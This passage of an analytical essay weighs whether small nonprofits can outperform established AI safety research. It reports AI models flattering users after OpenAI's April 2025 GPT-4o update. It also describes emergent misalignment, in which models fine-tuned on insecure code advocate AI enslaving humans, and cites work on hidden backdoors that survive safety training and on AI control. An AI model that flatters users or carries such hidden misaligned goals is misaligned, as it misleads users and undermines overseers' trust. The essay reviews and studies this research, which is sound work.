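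The neglect before 2017 also had a different cause from those in Yudkowsky's theory. By Christiano's account, researchers ignored the idea because they thought it was impractical, and an inexpensive demonstration was enough to prove them wrong. Bad incentives would have been harder to remove. Habryka also recalled, though he wasn't sure he remembered correctly, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF's commercial importance because companies weren't already working on it. If so, Christiano had wrongly assumed that companies would already be pursuing any profitable idea, when they had overlooked this one.

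### The flattering update of April 2025

Training models to please people also teaches them to flatter if people like flattery. Researchers call this sycophancy. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a business might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what the users want.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

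According to OpenAI, several changes probably combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thinks this combination weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make training favour flattery, even if neither the ratings nor the main reward changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest answer 3 and the flattering one 8. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.9 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

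OpenAI had some warning, as a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

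The quick withdrawal shows that a company will fix a fault once it becomes embarrassing. But ordinary market research had failed to detect this fault, because the users' approval was part of the problem.

### Have companies fixed it?

The best evidence since then comes from a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, and models from Anthropic and Google. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. For example, if people approved 40% of the time, the models would approve about 60% of the time.

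The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One person had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Strangers on a forum may be harsher than a friend would be, which could explain some of the difference between the forum's judgments and the models'. That explanation works less well for a third set of questions, in which the models approved of conduct such as forging signatures and deliberate lying 47% of the time.

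The flattery affected people's intentions, and perhaps their behaviour. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that in one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an approving chatbot or a less approving one. Across the experiments, even a single flattering exchange made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve the conflict. The effect was the same when the chatbot gave the same answers in a neutral tone, so a company can't solve the problem just by making its chatbot less gushing.

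Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering answers more, and HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that they also became more likely to rely on such answers in future. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes the study's conclusion that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pointing to their recent work to reduce sycophancy.

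GPT-5 came out after OpenAI had made its promises, so the problem continued after them. Averages over 11 models can't show whether GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, but there are some signs of improvement. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways of getting a later version of ChatGPT to flatter or agree with her. It questioned her claim that AI writing is easy to spot, even after she mentioned her 15 years as a technology journalist. But when she reversed her opinion about social media, its answer moved partly in the same direction. Five informal tests are weak evidence, and the users she quotes disagreed about whether the problem had gone away.

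Companies have probably removed the most obvious flattery from their models but left a milder kind that users enjoy. If users prefer it, a company that removed it while others didn't could lose them to a competitor. This would be a bad equilibrium in Yudkowsky's sense, although nobody has shown that many users would switch.

### Work that raters cannot judge

People can also choose the wrong answer because they don't understand the work. In a 2017 experiment with human raters, the method never got past the first level of the game Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. InstructGPT gave long, cautious answers to simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told the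 contractors to reward humility.

The formula shows why hiring more raters doesn't help. Suppose a model writes two programs, one plain but correct and the other elegant but with a hidden security flaw. If 80% of raters miss the flaw and choose the elegant program, the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 higher, the gap that predicts an 80% preference. Ten thousand more raters of the same kind would measure that gap more precisely, but the gap would still favour the flawed program. The main model would then learn to write more programs like the flawed one.

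Christiano expected this difficulty from the start. He also thought that a system trained this way might behave well only until it could overpower the people judging it. He regarded RLHF as a first step and expected researchers to add AI assistants that help people find faults. Some critics objected that RLHF hides problems by removing their visible symptoms, so nobody looks for a deeper solution. He answered that researchers can still train models without it, or train them with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. This is a good answer as long as stronger raters exist, but there might be none for systems more capable than any person. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

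Customers are in the same position as raters, because they can't pay more for a correct program than for a flawed one that looks the same to them. Some flaws show up later, when the program crashes or a thief breaks in. Companies then have a reason to prevent further failures, but this is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

### What the market pays for

Whether companies fix a fault seems to depend on whether their customers notice it and whether they mind.

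| Fault | Do customers notice? | Do they mind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions | Yes | Yes | OpenAI greatly reduced it by 2022 |
| Extreme flattery | Yes, once the model is in wide use | Many do | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Mild flattery | Often not | Many prefer it | Still common in the 2026 study |
| Mistakes too subtle for raters | No, or only later | Yes, if they find out | More ratings of the same kind don't help |

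The market therefore supplies a good deal of alignment, in the everyday sense that models do what customers ask. It does much less to fix faults that customers like or can't see, and it undersupplies protection for people who aren't customers, because that protection is a public good. MIRI's researchers worried most about faults that nobody can see in time, and RLHF's commercial success is no evidence that companies will solve those.

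Judged by the six conditions, RLHF did very well on several that MIRI's mathematics failed. A handful of people made quick progress, an employer paid for it, and other companies used the results. The researchers could also tell progress from error by checking which answers people preferred, as long as the raters could tell good answers from bad ones. But it is doubtful that the problem was systematically neglected, because one inexpensive demonstration was enough to change researchers' minds. The importance of the problem depends on whether RLHF leads to methods that work for systems people can't evaluate.

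The profits that led companies to adopt RLHF also made it likely that someone else would have developed it if its original developers hadn't. A small group that wants to change the outcome has a better chance if it works on model faults that customers enjoy or can't detect, but companies will have less reason to use what it finds.

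## Two findings by small organisations since 2025

In February 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, and several other institutions reported a fault in language models that ordinary customers were unlikely to notice. A month later, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a new way to measure how capable such models are. Both results influenced the rest of the field far more than MIRI's mathematics did, so they are among the best recent evidence that a small group can find what larger institutions have missed.

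### A model trained to write insecure code

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on examples of a particular task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the first result, describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training set contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The team had adapted the requests from an earlier study led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and removed any mention of security.

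They expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, recommended something illegal or praised Nazi ideology. On eight test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The team called it emergent misalignment. Nobody had predicted it, and it surprised other researchers too.

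The result is convincing mainly because of three comparisons. The team trained one model on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly asking for it, for example to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same broad way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

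Training on data other than code also produced misalignment. The team told a model to be evil, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and then trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes gave misaligned answers, most often when a question was formatted like the training examples. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

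The percentages are less precise than they look. GPT-4o itself scored how harmful each answer was, and the team concedes that its questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model for one narrow purpose will probably test it for that purpose, and that test could miss the change.

### OpenAI looks for the cause

Within four months, OpenAI published a follow-up that credits the original team. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect with other training data and with reinforcement learning. They then used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. These are additional neural networks that break the activity down into features, many of which match a recognisable topic or style.

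One feature, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activity could be used to predict whether a model would behave this way. This fits the idea about intention. If a model has learned from text about many kinds of people, further training on answers that only a careless or malicious person would give may strengthen whatever it uses to imitate such people.

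OpenAI also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of the follow-up, insecure examples had to make up at least 75% of the training data to cause the misalignment. The fault therefore seems easy to repair for a company that knows about it, but the danger is greater when a developer never checks.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn (2026) continued the work in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studying four models that anyone can download. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. The team searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Language models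 transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reused the insecure code to create a misaligned model and had it write number sequences. Training on those sequences could misalign a second model, even after the researchers had removed 666 and other numbers with bad associations.

It is less clear that anything systematic had kept others from finding the effect. In Yudkowsky's model of academia, researchers quickly take any clear opportunity to earn citations. This result was published at a leading machine-learning conference and then in *Nature*, so academics would have had strong reasons to pursue it if they had known about it. They hadn't suspected it, which is a different explanation from bad incentives. Fine-tuning is so common that somebody else would probably have noticed the effect eventually. The team's counterfactual impact was to bring the discovery forward by an unknown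 number of months or years.

### How METR turns task times into one number

METR's result took more planning and much more labour. AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, but a score of 70% on one benchmark is hard to compare with 40% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

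The 26 authors assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. In one short task, which takes a person about three seconds, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. In a longer one, which takes about eight hours, it has to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers had no usable human time for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated one for each.

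The time *t* for a task is the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, for instance, *t* is 60 minutes. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The number β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

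The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With β at 0.86, a value chosen to match the study's typical results, a model with that horizon would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour ones. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 22-minute figure.

Kwa and colleagues did this for 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds. Horizons had doubled about every 207 days, with a margin of error of 166 to 240 days. Getting from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about six and a half more doublings, or less than four years at that rate. Allowing for uncertainty, they calculated that horizons would pass a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued.

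The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If the tasks were easier for AI than typical work of the same length, so that every horizon was twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would still be the same.

Richard Ngo had already proposed comparing AI with people in this way, and other writers had discussed similar ideas, but METR collected the data. The theory of neglect fits this case better than it fits emergent misalignment, because paying professionals for thousands of hours of test work is expensive and everybody can use the result for free. But companies were not ignoring the problem, since OpenAI researchers built a test at about the same time from 1,400 real freelance programming jobs worth more than $1 million in total.

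### When the tasks became too short

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. METR (2026) reported a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days on the enlarged set, compared with 165 on the old tasks. Estimates for individual models changed much more, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57%.

Even the larger set is now too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR regards horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper about coding agents, follows METR's rule of leaving such models out of the trend. Under the formula, with β still at 0.86, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 64% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should complete 77%. If there are ten such tasks, the difference is about one extra success, which could easily be luck. Longer tasks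 would be needed to separate the two models clearly.

Longer tasks cost more. The forum essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including task design. METR already has too few staff to measure every new model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure some late or skip them.

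In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check such answers, so part of the measure now depends on METR's own judgement.

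### Who uses the chart, and what critics say

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI's abilities and risks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has called METR's measure the best available for predicting very capable AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the chart was many people's first introduction to the idea that AI would be a big deal. This reach is unusual for a nonprofit's research, though the people who share the chart often ignore its limits.

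Some of the criticism concerns the statistics. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons without assuming that longer tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

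Another reanalysis supports METR's own view of which of its results are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took to complete tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

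The more damaging criticism is that success on METR's tasks is weak evidence of how well models do real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

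Much of this gap may come from whose work is timed. In one of METR's experiments, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the software's maintainers. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so they resemble the contractors' times. If a company's own experts are ten times as fast, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Naam's larger figures also come from extending METR's trend to newer models with a different index, so METR isn't responsible for all of the error. But even a threefold gap matters to someone predicting when AI will replace researchers, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

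Naam could make this criticism only because two companies had published their records, about 18 months after METR's paper. Both companies reported success by task length, much as METR had. METR probably influenced how people discuss progress, but companies can collect better evidence on real work whenever they choose.

### What the companies had to provide

Neither group could have built the models it studied. Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o only because OpenAI allowed outsiders to do so. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples takes very little computing power compared with training a model from scratch. They used a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba for experiments that required access to the model itself. If every developer had kept its models closed and refused outside fine-tuning, the team might never have seen the effect.

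METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR needs little more than that to measure a public model's horizon, but it needs information that only the company has to judge whether that company's AI is safe. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that when METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist to confirm that its measurements were not misleading.

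By 2026 companies were cooperating more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. METR also investigated an incident at OpenAI that August, since outsiders are more likely to trust an account that doesn't come only from the company involved.

The limits of this cooperation became clear in November, when four METR researchers finished 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to say that evidence was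 missing but not to publish it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as donors once had to trust MIRI's judgement about its private research.

METR also has personal ties to the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of the assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer during a project must withdraw. No METR employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR admits that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

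There is some evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey behind it was too small. Anthropic still gave METR access for the longer assessment. But one example can't show what METR would do if a company threatened to end its access, and a company can choose a more agreeable evaluator unless the law requires an independent one.

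| Condition | Emergent misalignment | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| The problem matters | Yes, since companies often fine-tune models | Yes, since forecasts and safety rules depend on what models can do |
| Something systematic causes its neglect | Doubtful: journals reward such findings | Plausible: human times are costly to collect and everyone shares the benefit |
| A few people can make progress | Yes: nine authors | Yes: 26 authors |
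| They can tell progress from error | Yes for the effect, less so for the practical danger | Yes for the trend on these tasks, poorly for real work |
| They can get the resources | Yes, if companies allow fine-tuning or release models | Yes so far, but longer tasks are expensive |
| Others use the results | Yes, in research at OpenAI and universities | Yes, in forecasts and policy reports |

In the last row, OpenAI's follow-up shows that a company understood the fault and could repair it, and METR's chart shows that people pay attention to a measurement. Either could change what a company does, but they don't prove that AI has become safer, and neither paper shows how to align a model more capable than its developers.

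### Two successes out of how many?

This section includes both cases because they succeeded. Suppose 50 small groups each have a 4% chance of producing a famous result, to use invented numbers. The chance that at least two succeed is about 60%, but a donor who picked one group in advance would have a 96% chance of picking one that doesn't. Two successes therefore show that small groups can make important discoveries, but not that they are usually a good investment.

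Groups that achieved less are harder to find, because organisations rarely publish full accounts of their failures. MIRI is an exception, as it said openly that its newer research had failed. Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, first tried to build a filter that would almost never miss a description of somebody being injured. The filter did not meet that standard, and Redwood later turned to ways of using AI safely even when it can't be trusted. Ought, a nonprofit that had studied how to split hard questions into parts people can check, moved towards building a research assistant, which became a separate company in 2023.

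A change of course can be a sensible response to evidence, and closure doesn't always mean the research was poor. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped create the field, but it closed in 2024 after years of administrative trouble with the faculty it belonged to. Neither these examples nor the two successes are a random sample. Estimating how often small groups succeed would require listing every group that donors supported in a particular year and following all of them, including those that published no papers.

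Such a count would also need a comparison with universities and companies, which have made similar discoveries, such as the Stanford study of flattery. Hubinger's study, by Anthropic and several partners, showed that a model can keep a hidden harmful behaviour through safety training, and it supplied the coding requests for the emergent misalignment study. Outsiders did only part of the work on emergent misalignment, whose nine authors were affiliated with universities in four countries and the British government's AI Security Institute as well as two nonprofits.

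The small groups may have had more freedom to follow an odd result or spend months timing people at work. That could make each of their researchers more productive on such questions than a typical researcher elsewhere, though nobody can calculate the difference from two papers. This freedom is less of an advantage once a question becomes popular. OpenAI could examine its own models' internal features within months of the first report, and it holds records of real work that METR could not afford to collect.

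## Who does AI safety research in 2026 and who pays for it

In 2013, Yudkowsky's main evidence for MIRI's plan was that almost nobody else was working on the problem. OpenAI's quick follow-up to the emergent misalignment result suggests that this has changed. If established institutions now do most of the useful research, AI safety does not meet the second condition of the civilizational inadequacy argument, systematic neglect, even if it did ten years ago.

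### Counting the researchers

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the safety organisations he knew of, looked at their staff pages and publications, and guessed how many full-time people each one had. He arrived at about 600 people doing technical research and 500 working on policy, governance and advocacy. Sorting his 604 technical staff by employer gives roughly this picture:

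| Employer | Technical staff, 2025 | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Four large AI developers | 90 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Other companies | 73 | Goodfire 29 |
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 259 | METR 31, Apart Research 30 |
| Universities | 131 | Stanford 20 |
| Government bodies | 51 | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

These numbers are probably too low. One reader said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years when he updated the count, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. His method gives about 50 for 2015, but a reader who remembered that year thought there had been 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. By these estimates, the field grew about twentyfold in ten years.

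The number of safety researchers at AI companies depends heavily on who qualifies as one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese found 85 at the first three companies. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI, where Olson counted about 200 people and McAleese counted 15. Six months of hiring between the two counts can't explain a gap that large. McAleese counted only teams that worked full time on advancing safety research, while Olson presumably included many people who make current products safer. The narrower count is more relevant here, because nobody disputes that companies have a reason to make their products work.

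### Safety's share of AI research

AI safety research has grown much faster when measured by publications than by staff lists. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. These made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come.

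The share of papers that are about safety also depends on how safety is defined. In the same data, it was 0.7% for 2019 to 2022. A Georgetown University study that also counted work on ethics put it at about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. More than half of the 2,328 papers are about how neural networks work internally or how to find and resist attacks on them, which is also useful for ordinary products. Only 234, or 0.4% of everything the conferences accepted, are about overseeing systems that are hard to supervise, deception by AI, controlling AI that can't be trusted, or the theory of ideal agents. All of AI safety had about the same share in 2019.

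Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established safety organisations. Those organisations and their funders were involved in five of the nine papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 that the study could check in 2026. Academics have entered the field now that safety research brings them grants and publications, as Yudkowsky's explanation of the earlier neglect predicts. But advanced AI came closer at about the same time, so this fits equally well with Shulman's view that they were waiting until it was closer.

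### The money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about 11 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in general support over five years.

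Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published its list of AI safety grants by November. The list leaves out what companies spend on their own safety staff and nearly all government spending. For comparison, in 2014 MIRI, one of very few organisations in the field, had a budget of $950,000.

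Spending on AI itself is far larger. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest US technology firms invested about $670 in 2025 for each dollar from the safety funders, and were expected to invest about $410 in 2026. The comparison is rough, because many of the firms' data centres serve existing customers and do little to make AI more capable, but the falling ratio does show that safety funding is growing faster than the firms' investment. The number of people working on safety may have grown more slowly than the number working on AI capabilities. McAleese found that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, and a reader estimated 30% to 40% for capabilities staff.

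Good safety projects now find money much more easily than MIRI did. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), a Coefficient grantmaker wrote that donors hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but had too few people to choose the grants. He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. One reader who had chosen grants for another fund was puzzled because he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some such groups had just received grants, some were waiting for staff to review them, and others could use more money but would do less good with it than Coefficient's other options.

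### A small circle with one main funder

More than half of the 2026 money in Manifund's list comes from Coefficient. Of the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and only ten credit the next most common philanthropic funder. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, says that funders, nonprofit researchers and company employees in the field are often close friends, former colleagues or partners, and that many live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

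Transformer's main concern is that ideas in such a circle get too little criticism. Many safety researchers publish on forums or as preprints and skip peer review, which they consider too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, keep rediscovering existing methods. One group of researchers compared studies of AI scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They feared that committed researchers were again reading too much into ambiguous behaviour.

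Companies distort research in a different way. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start.

The criticism concerns the fourth condition, whether a group can tell progress from error. MIRI was weak on this when it kept its research private and rejected academic judges, and a larger field can have the same weakness if its members all know and fund one another. But hundreds of safety papers a year now pass peer review at conferences, and most have no known link to the safety organisations, which weakens the criticism. Insularity is probably a bigger problem in the research furthest from commercial products, which rarely appears at those conferences.

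Future donations may make the field less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on the AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will have about $370 billion to give away. Giving 10% of that a year would provide about $37 billion annually across all causes. The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the companies' valuations. Some funders are trying to limit this dependence. Astralis, a foundation that expects to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says it will by default donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, which removes its own stake in their success but not that of donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares.

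### What one more researcher adds

The growth of the field makes it much harder for a small group to make more progress than everyone else combined. In 2015, a group of twelve with 18 others in the field would have needed to be more than 1.5 times as productive per person. With the 592 others in McAleese's 2025 count, they would need to be more than 49 times as productive. Even the UK institute's 50 technical staff would need to be about 11 times as productive. A small group could once discount most outside work heavily because the people doing it had other aims. That is difficult now that the others also work full time on safety, unless you agree with Yudkowsky that nearly all of them are avoiding the hard problems.

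An additional researcher also probably contributes less than before, because others have already done the easiest work. If the field's progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers *N* (progress = *k* log *N*), one more researcher adds about *k*/*N*, which is a twentieth as much in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 50. On this assumption, every doubling of the field adds the same amount of progress. The growth from 30 people to 604 was a little over four doublings, and the same gain again would require a field of about 12,000.

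Nobody has measured whether progress in alignment grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *N*. If it grows with the square root of *N* instead, one more researcher among 1,000 adds about 22% of what one adds among 50, compared with 5% under the logarithm. Coefficient thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which also suggests that the field hasn't run out of useful things to do. McAleese compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which he put at about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to keep hiring, since even a twentieth of what a researcher added when the field had 50 people may be worth paying for when the danger is large, but it doesn't support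 the claim that a small group will do better than everyone else.

### Problems that few people work on

By the same formula, an extra person adds more in the smaller parts of the field, other things being equal. McAleese's list contains only eight people at active organisations that work mainly on agent foundations, the theory MIRI worked on, which is fewer than worked on all of AI safety in 2015. If agent foundations were as important and as tractable as the rest of the field, one more person among eight would add about 75 times as much as one more among 604.

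The funders of 2026 know about agent foundations and have more money than they can easily spend, but few researchers have moved into the field. Some researchers do want funding. A small fund for work on corrigibility, or making AI accept correction, drew more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them. Lack of money may explain part of the neglect, and doubts about whether the research can succeed probably explain much of the rest.

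Publication counts can also make a subject look more neglected than it is. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only nine conference papers on control, the study of how to safely use AI systems that might be working against their users. But Redwood Research, which pioneered the subject, recently received more than $70 million for two years. The paper also counted five papers on model organisms, AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them, and two on the welfare of AI systems. Researchers publish much of this work elsewhere.

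AI safety as a whole is no longer neglected the way it was in 2013. It is still small compared with AI development, and parts of it have hardly any staff. A new group can still find an opening, but it needs to explain why the well-funded organisations that know about it have not pursued it.

### Did the people in charge respond?

In 2013 Muehlhauser asked whether the world's leaders would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts from people like Yudkowsky. He set out an argument for hope, crediting its basic structure to Shulman, though Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. The argument was that AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous, that leaders who see the signals will probably take safety measures, and that things will go well if they do. Muehlhauser took little comfort from this because he thought there was more than a 10%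 chance of no visible signals, that leaders often fail to act even with plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably be insufficient.

The signals have included public releases of more capable models every few months and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that his colleagues predicted such things many years ago. A sudden last step could still come without its own warning, but so far Shulman's side of the argument has done better on this point.

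Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and McAleese counts 50 technical and 25 governance staff there. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nine of the institute's employees serve in the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report (2026). In May 2026, Singapore brought researchers together to encourage investment in safety research, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026). In October, Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

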